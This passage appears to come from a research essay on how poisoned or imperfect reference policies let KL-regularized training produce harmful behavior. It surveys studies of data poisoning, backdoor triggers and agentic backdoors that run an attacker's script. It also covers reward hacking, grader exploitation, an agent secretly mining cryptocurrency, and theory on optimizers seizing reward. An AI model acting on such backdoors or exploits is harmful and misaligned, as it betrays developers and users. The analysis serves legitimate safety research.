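This is the standard example of a poisoned reward with a clean reference, but the main experiments do not quite isolate that case. For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr also included the poisoned examples in the SFT data, and the resulting model was both the starting checkpoint and the reference. They state that the attack also works with clean SFT data, but the 5% threshold comes from runs in which the attacker had poisoned both the reward and the reference.

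Later work has extended the attack to training without a reward model. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. It reports that a small amount of poisoned training data is enough to plant a trigger that makes the model bypass its safety training. Here too, the attacker changes the training data and not the reference policy.

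A clean reference policy can help a learner resist data poisoning. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther et al., 2025) studies an attacker who wants the learner to end up within a chosen distance of a target policy. The attacker knows the reference policy but cannot change it, and can only add preference pairs to the dataset. For RLHF without a KL penalty, the bounds on how many pairs the attacker needs depend on the number of possible states and actions. With the penalty, they depend instead on β and on the gap between the target and the reference. Under attack, DPO tends to stay near the reference more strongly than RLHF does, and this difference grows as the target gets farther from the reference.

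These results assume simple linear models and an attacker who can construct a pair of answers with any difference in features, so they are weak evidence of how many pairs an attacker would need against a real language model. But they suggest why an attacker might want to poison the reference as well. If the attacker can first move the reference toward the target, the preference data has a smaller gap to close.

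### Harm without a planted behavior

A model can learn to do harm without any adversary, because the proxy reward is wrong. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) traces one kind of reward hacking to chance fluctuations in preference data, which can make poor answers look better than they are. Lai and colleagues mention two reinforcement learning incidents in which nobody had planted anything. In the "goblin" episode, OpenAI traced a deployed model's odd behavior to an unnoticed reward signal. In the other, Alibaba's ROME agent opened a hidden network connection during training and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. The developers learned of this from firewall alerts, after monitoring of the training run had missed it.

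ROME's reference or starting model must have given these actions some probability, or training could not have sampled them. But a language model gives some probability to nearly every action it can take. The reference was imperfect in the ordinary way, and the remedy is to change the reward and limit what the agent can access.

A malicious instruction at run time changes the situation x but not how the policy responds to each situation, so it doesn't count as poisoning the reference policy. For example, someone might write in a repository comment that any AI agent should send the credentials to a certain address, and the coding agent might obey. Deleting the comment ends the problem. A trigger is also part of the input, so the two are easy to confuse, but a trigger works only on a model in which someone planted it. Giving the same input to a clean model distinguishes them. If the clean model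 also leaks the credentials, the input caused the leak.

An instruction that arrives at run time can become part of a model's weights if training rewards the model for following it. In one experiment by Lai and colleagues, an attacker's server answered a model's query and added an instruction to copy a product recommendation. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused, but Qwen3-8B copied the text, and reinforcement learning rewarded the copied text along with the correct answer. By late in training, Qwen3-8B mentioned the brand in 68% of its answers to 103 product questions that were not in the training data, up from 7%, even when it did not call the server. If a developer then froze that model as the reference for another round of training, the reference would be poisoned.

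### The "poisonous anchor"

The "poisonous anchor" effect is a different problem from a poisoned reference policy, despite the similar name. Some people use the term for a concern that Yang and colleagues discuss in their paper on DPO and RLHF: a KL penalty can keep a policy from finding solutions that the reference would hardly ever produce. If the company's reference gives a clever fix a probability of 10⁻⁹, the coding agent at β = 0.1 will probably never learn to use it, even if it earns 0.4 more reward than everything else. Yang and colleagues regard this as a property of the whole framework, and think that removing it would mean abandoning KL-regularized RLHF.

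The anchor in this sense limits capability because it gives good outputs too little probability, and no adversary is involved. A poisoned reference instead gives too much probability to harmful outputs.

### Bad references that nobody poisoned

DPO's relative measure does badly when the reference favors the worse of two answers, as ordinary references often do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without this measure, training might reward answers that were already likely. But Yuan, Yu and colleagues point out in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* that when the reference favors the rejected answer, DPO weakens its updates as soon as the policy does slightly better than the reference.

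Yang and colleagues measured how common this is in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary open model, with β = 0.1. In 45.5% of preference pairs, the reference favored the rejected answer so strongly that the optimal policy would still favor it. When they deliberately worsened the reference by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, the share rose to 53%, 57% and 60%, respectively. DPO on the remaining, correctly labeled data produced weak models from these references. Their method, which adds a correction for such pairs, did clearly better on the same benchmark.

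Neither the original model nor the degraded references in this experiment count as poisoned, because the answers were merely poor and the people who degraded the references were testing a method. However, the optimizer's result depends only on the probabilities, not on anyone's motives.

The case is harder when the bias concerns harm and comes from ordinary web text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI systems that behave badly. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. Two more got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes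 situations. The AI systems chose the harmful course in one model's documents and the safe course in the other's.

Each model was then tested on thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions to measure how often it chose the misaligned one. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks.

| Training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
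|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Differences persisted after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained with added documents about aligned AI. The model trained with added documents about misaligned AI also ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. But such documents caused a lasting increase in misalignment in some runs where Tice and colleagues added them only toward the end of pretraining.

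The percentages are not values of ε, because a model that has to choose between two printed options may pick the harmful one far more often than it would produce it unprompted. The models were also small, and Tice and colleagues did only one training run for each condition. The experiment does show that ordinary text can shift a model's odds of harm before any developer has trained it to be an assistant.

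By the definition above, the model trained on ordinary web text is not poisoned, since the people who wrote the text were not trying to make the model misbehave. If an adversary had slipped in the documents on misaligned AI for that purpose, the resulting model would be poisoned, at least for the article scenarios, even though it could have the same weights as the one the researchers trained. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse the mechanism, but note that the harmful effect was modest and that simpler methods exist.

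The definition includes intent, even though the optimizer's behavior does not depend on it, because an adversary can choose where to put the probability. Web text spreads a bias over whatever people happened to write about, and most of those outputs will earn no particular reward. An adversary can put the probability on an output that passes every test, in situations that nobody is likely to check. The worst-case bounds are rather pessimistic for accidental biases, but a competent attacker will aim for the worst case.

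### Dormant behavior and dishonest teachers

A planted behavior may do almost no harm until something rewards it. The models that Lai and colleagues trained hardly ever called the attacker's server until reinforcement learning made the calls common, but they were poisoned from the start. An unpoisoned model would have practically no chance of sending questions to that particular address, so even a rate too low to notice is many times higher than ε₀. If no reward ever favored the calls, the poison might stay inert, but the reference would still count as poisoned because the definition doesn't depend on the reward.

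Each call also looks harmless on its own. The model uses an ordinary tool, gets a correct answer and passes it on. A call belongs to the harmful set because of who runs the server and what they do with the questions, and neither appears in the output.

The remaining hard case is a model that an honest developer trained from a poisoned teacher. In on-policy distillation, the teacher is in effect the reference, so a poisoned teacher is by definition a poisoned reference. Less obviously, the student can pick up the planted behavior from harmless-looking data and later be used as a reference itself. Researchers use the term subliminal learning for a student acquiring a trait of its teacher from training data unrelated to that trait.

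Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that a backdoor can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on number sequences from that teacher, with no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. Answering in French is harmless, and the student acquired only part of the backdoor, but no filter for suspicious content would have caught the numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) warns that behavioral audits may also miss such a transfer, because nobody knows which trait to test for.

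*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that subliminal learning does not appear when the teacher and student come from different base models. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), the teacher determines the direction of the shift in the student's behavior and the data determines its size.

A student counts as poisoned if its own ε rose because an adversary shaped the teacher to raise it, even if nobody tampered with the student or its data. If the student did not inherit the poisoning, perhaps because it came from a different base model, it is clean even though its teacher was poisoned. The company would have to know a good deal about its model's ancestry to tell whether the model is poisoned or clean.

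### Passing tests and serving as a reference

A behavioral test can miss rare behavior that an optimizer can exploit. Suppose one model leaks credentials in one task in a thousand and another in one task in a billion. The first has a 61% chance of showing no leak in a test of 500 tasks, in which case a tester would have no reason to prefer either model. If the company deploys them as they are, both will behave well on nearly every task. But if it uses them as references with β = 0.04 and the original rewards of 0.6 and 1, the optimal policy leaks 95.7% of the time with the first and about 0.002% of the time with the second.

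Some common ways of testing widen the gap. Rando and Tramèr, for example, evaluated their chat models by having each one pick its most probable token at every step. This is reasonable for seeing typical behavior, but a harmful answer whose first distinctive token has a probability of 0.3 may never appear. Tests that omit the trigger don't show how the model behaves when the trigger is present. And if an adversary has only made safe solutions rarer, the rate of harmful outputs doesn't change, so the model just looks a bit less capable.

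Tice and colleagues' scenarios force a choice between a safe action and a harmful one. This kind of test comes closer to measuring what an optimizer responds to, because it measures the relative odds of the two actions. But the tester has to think of the harmful action in advance, which a trusted reference was meant to make unnecessary.

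## Why even an honest imitation leaves room for harm

A reference policy is usually an imitation. The company trusts its engineers, who would never send credentials to an outsider, but it cannot regularize the agent toward the engineers themselves, so it trains a model on records of their work and regularizes the agent toward that model. Even if nobody tampers with the records or the weights, the model gives some probability to actions the engineers would never take, and an optimizer can increase that probability. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this case, which provides a baseline for judging what a poisoner adds.

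### Demonstrator, imitation and optimized policy

The demonstrator is the trusted policy whose behavior is recorded in the data, here the engineers. The imitation is the model that learns to predict that behavior and then serves as the reference policy. The optimized policy pursues reward while staying close to the imitation.

The safety argument needs the optimized policy to be close to the demonstrator, but developers control only two other divergences. Training on the records keeps KL(demonstrator‖imitation) small, and the penalty keeps KL(optimized‖imitation) small. These do not guarantee that the optimized policy is close to the demonstrator, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

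Cohen and colleagues use a one-action example to prove that a policy can match a close imitation of the engineers without being close to the engineers themselves. Suppose the engineers never leak, the imitation leaks with probability 0.001, and the optimized policy is a copy of the imitation. The divergence from the engineers to the imitation is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, and the divergence from the optimized policy to the imitation is zero. But the divergence from the optimized policy to the engineers is infinite, because the policy sometimes leaks and the engineers never do. It is infinite for any nonzero leak probability, however small.

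This policy still leaks only once in a thousand tasks, so its infinite divergence is not a disaster in itself. The practical problem is that an error too small to matter much in training can make a large difference in optimization. If the imitation gives a small probability δ to something the engineers never do, its training loss rises by only about δ nats. Reducing δ from 0.001 to 0.000001 therefore improves the loss by less than 0.001 nats. But the same reduction doubles an optimizer's divergence from the imitation if it switches entirely to that action, from 6.9 to 13.8 nats. Smaller shifts add much less divergence. At β = 0.1, the coding agent has a leak rate of 5.2% but is only 0.16 nats from the imitation.

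### What a Bayesian imitator cannot rule out

Under the paper's main theorem, harm remains possible even if the imitator learns about as well as any learner could in principle, so better learning alone does not rule it out.

A Bayesian imitator starts with many candidate models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight. It multiplies each weight by the probability its model gave the observed behavior, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions. Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, is the most general version. It includes every computable model and gives a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The Kolmogorov complexity of something, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it.

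Suppose the engineers' records end in 2026. They fit the models "work as the engineers do" and "work as the engineers do until 2030, then make the tests pass by any means" equally well. The second model is longer, so it starts with less weight, but the records provide no evidence against it. The proof makes this precise for any event E that a program can recognize and that has not yet happened.

1. Take any program in the imitator's collection. Write a variant that behaves identically until E happens and then searches for actions whose expected reward exceeds some level v.
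2. The variant is longer by at most Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d bits. These specify the reward function U, the event, a number s that tells the search when to stop, and a fixed amount of code d for the search and the switch. The variant's starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so the data leave the ratio of their weights unchanged.
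4. Every program has such a variant, and all the weights sum to 1, so the variants together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total. When E first happens, the imitator therefore gives every later course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking search gives it.
5. The KL divergence from the search to the imitator is then at most Δ · ln 2 nats, or about 0.69 nats per bit.

This bound on the KL divergence covers everything the agent does after the switch. If Δ is 100 bits, the divergence is at most 69 nats, whether the agent then works for an hour or a decade. An optimizer that is still allowed to diverge by that much when E happens can earn more than v, and v can be any level below the maximum, although a level very close to the maximum may take more bits to specify. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with agents for which near-maximal reward requires something unacceptable,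 such as seizing control of the reward signal. For such an agent, a limit this loose permits the unacceptable behavior even if no demonstrator would ever do it.

The theorem is less informative about small budgets. Code for a search would probably take hundreds of bits in any ordinary programming language, although Cohen and colleagues call d small. If Δ is 1,000, the bound is 693 nats, far above the 10 or 20 nats that a developer might allow for a single conversation. But a long-running agent's allowance can reach that bound. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, it adds up to 693 nats after about 69,000 tokens, and an agent that simply imitates until E happens will have used none of it.

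Switching to a different measure of closeness does not necessarily help. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, the optimizer raises the probability only of actions that maximize expected reward, even if the reference is the demonstrator itself. A KL limit does rule out actions to which the reference gives zero probability, but this offers little protection with a Solomonoff imitator, which gives some probability to every computable behavior.

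### Why more data hardly helps

More records eliminate some of the variants. Once the engineers have worked through 2030 without changing their behavior, a model that predicted a change in 2030 loses its weight. The surviving variants predict a change after some event that has not happened yet, and the simplest such event gradually becomes more complex as records accumulate. More training data raises the theorem's bound only in this way.

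Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm. The proof uses events of the form "this is step T". Most large numbers take many bits to specify, but some, such as 2 to the power 1,000, have very short descriptions, and there are always more of these numbers ahead, however long the history.

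The next such number may be extremely far away, so a cruder calculation is more useful than this limit for practical timescales. The event "this is task number N" is new when it occurs and takes only slightly more than log₂ N bits to describe. Going from 100,000 records to 10 million therefore raises the penalty for switching at the next task by only about 5 nats. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

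None of this makes the imitation dangerous by itself, because a hypothesis with a weight of 2^−100 will practically never affect an agent that only samples from the imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They reject the argument that an imitator might learn to pursue some goals optimally because optimal behavior is simpler to describe than human behavior. They reply that a model would have to be "curiously cumbersome" to act as a human would in most contexts and optimally in a few special ones.

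That reply is compatible with the theorem, although the theorem relies on cumbersome models. Such a model needs extra bits to describe, so it has a low weight. The low weight protects very well when the agent only samples, but an optimizer under a KL limit can follow the model while adding only log(1/weight) to its KL divergence.

### The Mixtral experiment

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model then close to the state of the art. They used the base model, trained only to predict text. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a dialogue, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent's reward was a small classifier's score, from 0 to 1, of how positive the reply sounded. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The reference policy was also the base model, so without training the agent would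 have continued the dialogue as that model does.

They first tried a constant KL penalty per token. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so heavy that the agent never started to learn. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole episode but could choose when to use it. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

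The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many of them fit into one episode. The agents used much of their budget early to establish the pattern of silence. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for all this, but the agents with that budget used nearly all of it to move toward empty replies and partly succeeded.

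GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of pairs in which the agent with the larger budget won.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

When Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on episodes twice as long with the same total divergence budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. The average divergence per token had halved, yet the behavior was no closer to the base model's. They conclude that developers should consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

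A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the reference does only once in about 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training would show a teacher repeatedly answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent is farther from the people who wrote the text than from the model that imitates them, but they did not measure this. Web text also contains blank worksheets and broken transcripts, so some of the probability that Mixtral assigns to silence could be accurate imitation.

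The researchers say their experiment does not directly confirm the theorem, because both the base model and the reinforcement learning were too weak. It does support the claims that an imitator assigns some probability to simple behavior its demonstrators would avoid, and that an optimizer can exploit this. It does not show that near-maximal reward can generally be achieved by behavior with a short description. Silence was probably optimal here, but that was not why it was simple. The outcome was also unhelpful rather than catastrophic.

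In a LessWrong thread about the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter compared the result to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. The commenter suggested applying the penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the dialogue would also have to look normal. A teacher who never speaks would stand out in a summary, even though each silent turn adds little to the penalty. The suggestion is untested, and the commenter was unsure whether odd summaries would get low probabilities.

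### What a poisoner adds

Neither the theorem nor the experiment involves an adversary, so applying them to poisoning requires inference. Under the theorem, an ideal imitator always assigns some probability to behaving normally until a new kind of event occurs and then maximizing reward. A poisoner who uses a trigger plants a behavior of the same form, with the trigger as the event and a chosen harmful action in place of reward maximization. Before optimization begins, the poisoner has thus given this kind of behavior a much higher probability than the tiny one an optimizer would otherwise have to exploit.

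Poisoning the reference policy lowers the regularization penalty for switching to the new behavior. Suppose an honest imitation gives the switch a weight of 2^−100, and a poisoner raises its probability to 0.001 or to one half. The coding agent works through a series of tasks in one session, with β = 0.1, and a leak earns 0.4 more than an honest fix in each task. If the new behavior persists once it has begun, the agent incurs the penalty only once.

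| Probability of the switch | KL cost | Cost in reward | Tasks before it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−100 | 69 nats | 6.9 | 18 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 nats | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 nats | 0.07 | 1 |

Poisoning therefore matters most when tasks are short or the KL limit is tight. Over a long enough session, even the honest imitation in this example fails to prevent harm.

A planted behavior is also easier to find. The policy in the theorem has to compute how to get near-maximal reward, which requires a capable optimizer. A planted leak is a fixed routine, and ordinary reinforcement learning can reward it as soon as the agent samples it. Honest records count against a switch in behavior once the triggering event has occurred and the engineers have carried on as usual. Poisoned records show the trigger followed by the harmful action, so a few examples may be enough to outweigh the longer description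 that a switch requires.

The gap between an honest and a poisoned reference is not always large, though. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the KL divergence that a behavior requires from an honest reference, and the actual divergence may be much lower. In the Mixtral experiment, agents with a KL budget of 20 nats could fall silent for most of an episode even though nobody had planted that behavior in the reference. A poisoner gains most by planting specific behavior that an honest model would almost never produce, such as contacting one particular server.

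### Real networks are not ideal Bayesian predictors

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and a language model does not keep an explicit list of programs. Cohen and colleagues rely partly on an argument by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that neural networks generalize well because they roughly share Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. Ebtekar and Cohen cite newer research on this simplicity bias in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), but they too say only that the bias may explain the networks' success. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison.

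If the comparison fails, the theorem's minimum of 2^−Δ no longer applies, and a real network might give the switch far less probability, or far more. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors whose training loss is within η bits of the ideal Bayesian predictor's. Such a predictor's extra error, averaged over all environments weighted by their prior probability, is at most proportional to η. In a single environment with prior weight w, the extra error can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor, so a predictor that is almost ideal on average can still be very poor in a rare environment.

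Li and Teng's proof starts with an opening that the ideal predictor considers very unlikely and replaces the predictions that follow it with coin flips. If the opening has a probability of one in a million, the construction allows 10,000 such replacements for a total increase in loss of 0.01 bits. Likewise, if this opening triggers a harmful routine in a model half the time, and the model otherwise behaves as the ideal predictor would, its expected loss on honest data rises by at most a millionth of a bit. This is a worst case and not a finding about trained networks, but it means that a good training loss cannot show that a model behaves well after rare inputs.

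So the objection weakens the theorem as a description of language models, but it doesn't restore the safety guarantee. It also has little effect on the argument about poisoning, because researchers can measure the probability of a planted behavior directly, as Lai and colleagues did, without assuming that the network is Bayesian.

### Evidence and answers since the experiment

Models have improved enormously since Mixtral, and a better imitator should make fewer mistakes in familiar situations. But the theorem concerns unfamiliar situations, where better imitation need not help. Some newer evidence comes from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which describes training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems where the model could exploit the grader. Without regularization, the model did so up to 49.8% of the time under one of the prompts tested. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the exploit,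 but largely by preventing useful changes too, since accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's.

This result fits the claim by Cohen and colleagues that a KL limit has to be fairly tight to prevent near-maximal reward. The experiment does not test the theorem, because it does not compare the policy with a trusted demonstrator whose behavior is known. The experiment also shows that a strong enough penalty can prevent a bad outcome, at least for a small model on short tasks.

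The theoretical proposals change what the agent does when it is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues propose a reference that asks for help when its plausible models disagree. Ebtekar and Cohen drop the KL limit and use the imitator's open-mindedness to make the agent cautious. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent's prior also allows for a very bad reward of −L. By the same reasoning as in the theorem, the agent cannot rule out that everything will continue as before until a new event E, after which every reward will be −L. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor.

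Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), for a fixed constant C, the optimizing part of the agent never triggers E before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required, and a larger L also makes the agent refuse more harmless novelties. No computer can run the agent exactly, and they report no experiments.

The guarantee also depends on the mentors, who may be people or other AI policies, being trustworthy, because it restricts the optimizer's actions but not theirs. If an adversary has poisoned a mentor policy, an unfamiliar trigger could lead the agent to hand control to that policy.

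## How an adversary can put probability on harmful actions

An adversary can poison a reference policy by influencing the data it learns from or by supplying its weights. The routes differ mainly in the access they require. Anyone can post text on the public web, where developers collect much of their pretraining data. To plant fine-tuning data, an adversary has to get a job writing or labeling examples, or publish a dataset good enough that developers choose to download it. An adversary who publishes a whole model controls every weight in it, but someone still has to decide to build on it. In a variant of this attack, the planted behavior stays hidden until someone compresses the model.

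Most experiments on these methods measure how often a model shows the planted behavior without being rewarded for it. Putting that estimate of ε into the earlier formulas gives a prediction about an optimizer, but these experiments don't test the prediction.

### Text on the public web

Nobody can read a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens, so developers have to accept some text from strangers. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to test whether the effects of poisoning such text survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text. They then trained the models on clean data with SFT and DPO.

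Each poisoned model had one of four planted behaviors. For three of them, a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat the contents of its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favor one product over another or treat a false claim as true. All except the compliance attack still had a measurable effect after SFT and DPO. The gibberish attack was the strongest, working on up to 100% of triggered prompts and leaving behavior on other prompts unchanged. It persisted after SFT and DPO even when the poison made up only 0.001% of the training text.

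The compliance attack, the most worrying of the four, did not make the finished chatbots measurably less safe, but they often produced incoherent text after the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest the models may have been too weak to learn the full behavior.

An attacker could plausibly poison 0.1% of a corpus. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of the dataset they sampled from. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public discussion pages as another place to plant text. Because an attacker doesn't control what the developer keeps, the paper also introduces a method for estimating whether planted text remains after crawling and data cleaning. Filters for improbable text might remove gibberish, but Zhang and colleagues expect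 the documents for the prompt-repeating and false-belief attacks to pass most filters because they are written in ordinary English.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker may need only a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, rather than a fixed percentage of the training data. For a large model, even a small percentage is an enormous amount of text, since 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus is ten billion tokens. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times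 as much clean text as the smallest.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about 420,000 tokens. This agrees fairly well with the earlier experiments, in which the gibberish attack clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000.

Souly and colleagues also planted a switch from English to German in Pythia-6.9B, an open model, by resuming its pretraining. Again, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. They then tested whether simulated alignment training would remove the behavior, using German questions with English answers, which taught roughly the opposite of what they had planted. This training cut the attack's success rate to near zero in Pythia, and to below 30% but not to zero in a version of GPT-3.5-turbo that they had poisoned through fine-tuning.

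This result offers limited reassurance because Souly and colleagues did not run the test on the models trained with 250 gibberish documents, and a developer who does not know what an adversary has planted cannot deliberately train against it. Ordinary safety training might happen to cover the planted behavior, but this is unlikely for something as specific as a call to a particular server.

### Why the number of examples can matter more than their share

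A language model's behavior after a trigger should depend mainly on what followed that trigger in training, and much less on the rest of the corpus. This explanation of why the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant is an inference. Souly and colleagues point instead to larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text.

Suppose the trigger appears n times before the harmful action and m times before something harmless. A predictor that simply counted would learn a harm probability of n/(n + m), and the size of the corpus does not appear in that formula. A more realistic predictor also expects harm to be rare in general. If that expectation carries as much weight as k harmless occurrences, then

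ε = n/(n + m + k).

The table uses k = 1,000, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Poisoned occurrences (n) | Clean occurrences (m) | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 20% |
| 250 | 1,000 | 11% |
| 250 | 1,000,000 | 0.025% |
| 25 | 0 | 2.4% |

Suppose the developer adds clean text until the corpus is twenty times larger. If the trigger is a nonsense string, m stays at zero and ε stays at 20%, even though the poison's share of the corpus has fallen twentyfold. If the trigger is a common phrase, m grows with the corpus and ε shrinks almost in proportion. An adversary with few documents therefore has a reason to choose a rare trigger, but must later get it into the agent's input.

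In the running example with β = 0.1, the optimal policy leaks more than half the time once ε exceeds 1.8%. Using 25 poisoned occurrences would pass that threshold, because the planted behavior would appear in about 2.5% of attempts, a rate most researchers would call a failed attack.

The formula treats each context separately, so clean examples without the trigger have no effect on the backdoor. Real networks do not keep separate counts for each context, and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) shows that clean examples can make a backdoor stronger. A small set of poisoned examples sometimes failed to teach a model the backdoor, but the same examples worked reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. If every example in a certain format shows the bad behavior, the model cannot learn whether the format or the trigger calls for it. The clean examples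 rule out the format. A developer who tries to dilute suspected poison with similar clean data could therefore strengthen the backdoor.

### From planted text to an agent's actions

Gibberish is easy to plant, but it is also easy to notice. A planted action is a greater threat to the company with the coding agent, and Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that an attacker can plant one through web text. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with 0.1% poison in the main experiments. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through SFT, DPO and GRPO, all with clean data. The planted action was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker can change the script without touching the model again.

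Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. One imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. The other stated this rule as a fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a note on a software change. The technical prose worked much better and would also be harder for a filter to detect.

They also compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker must place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in that company's systems without the attacker's help. The table gives the results for the prose documents at the end of the pipeline. Hu and colleagues made 32 attempts at each prompt.

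| Model size | File path: at least once in 32 | File path: per attempt | Rare string: at least once in 32 | Rare string: per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figure of about 92% is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The per-attempt rate is a better estimate of ε. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, it ranged from 1.5% to 25.7% across training runs. Success rose consistently with model size, but whether this continues beyond 4 billion parameters is unknown.

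The comparison between triggers is not entirely fair. The file paths appeared in requests to set something up, where downloading a script is a natural response. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, and Hu and colleagues removed any that involved downloading or installing. They report that poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts on trigger-free prompts, but these prompts were shell tasks rather than setup requests without the path. Models trained without poison never produced the command.

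The most important result for a reference policy is that clean SFT made the command more likely. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model produced it in only 3.8% of attempts with the file-path trigger, because the model had not yet learned the agent's chat format. Clean SFT raised the rate to 48.7%, and a frozen copy of that SFT model then served as the reference for DPO. So although the developer in this experiment used only clean data after pretraining, the reference's ε was about one half on triggered prompts. Neither DPO nor GRPO removed the behavior.

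This attack needed far more documents than the gibberish attack. In one further run, with the rare string and the largest model, Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 poisoned documents. This was one two-hundredth of the usual amount, so they usually used around 500,000. The finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. That implies an average rate of at least 0.04% per attempt, which is too low for a dependable attack but about ten times the threshold calculated earlier for β = 0.04 and a reward advantage of 0.4. If someone used this agent as a reference while optimizing a score that favored the command, 2,500 documents might be enough. This is untested because nothing in the experiment rewarded the command.

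The planted command was also a fixed string. Hu and colleagues did not show that web text can plant behavior that adapts to context, such as inserting a different subtle flaw into each codebase.

### Fine-tuning data

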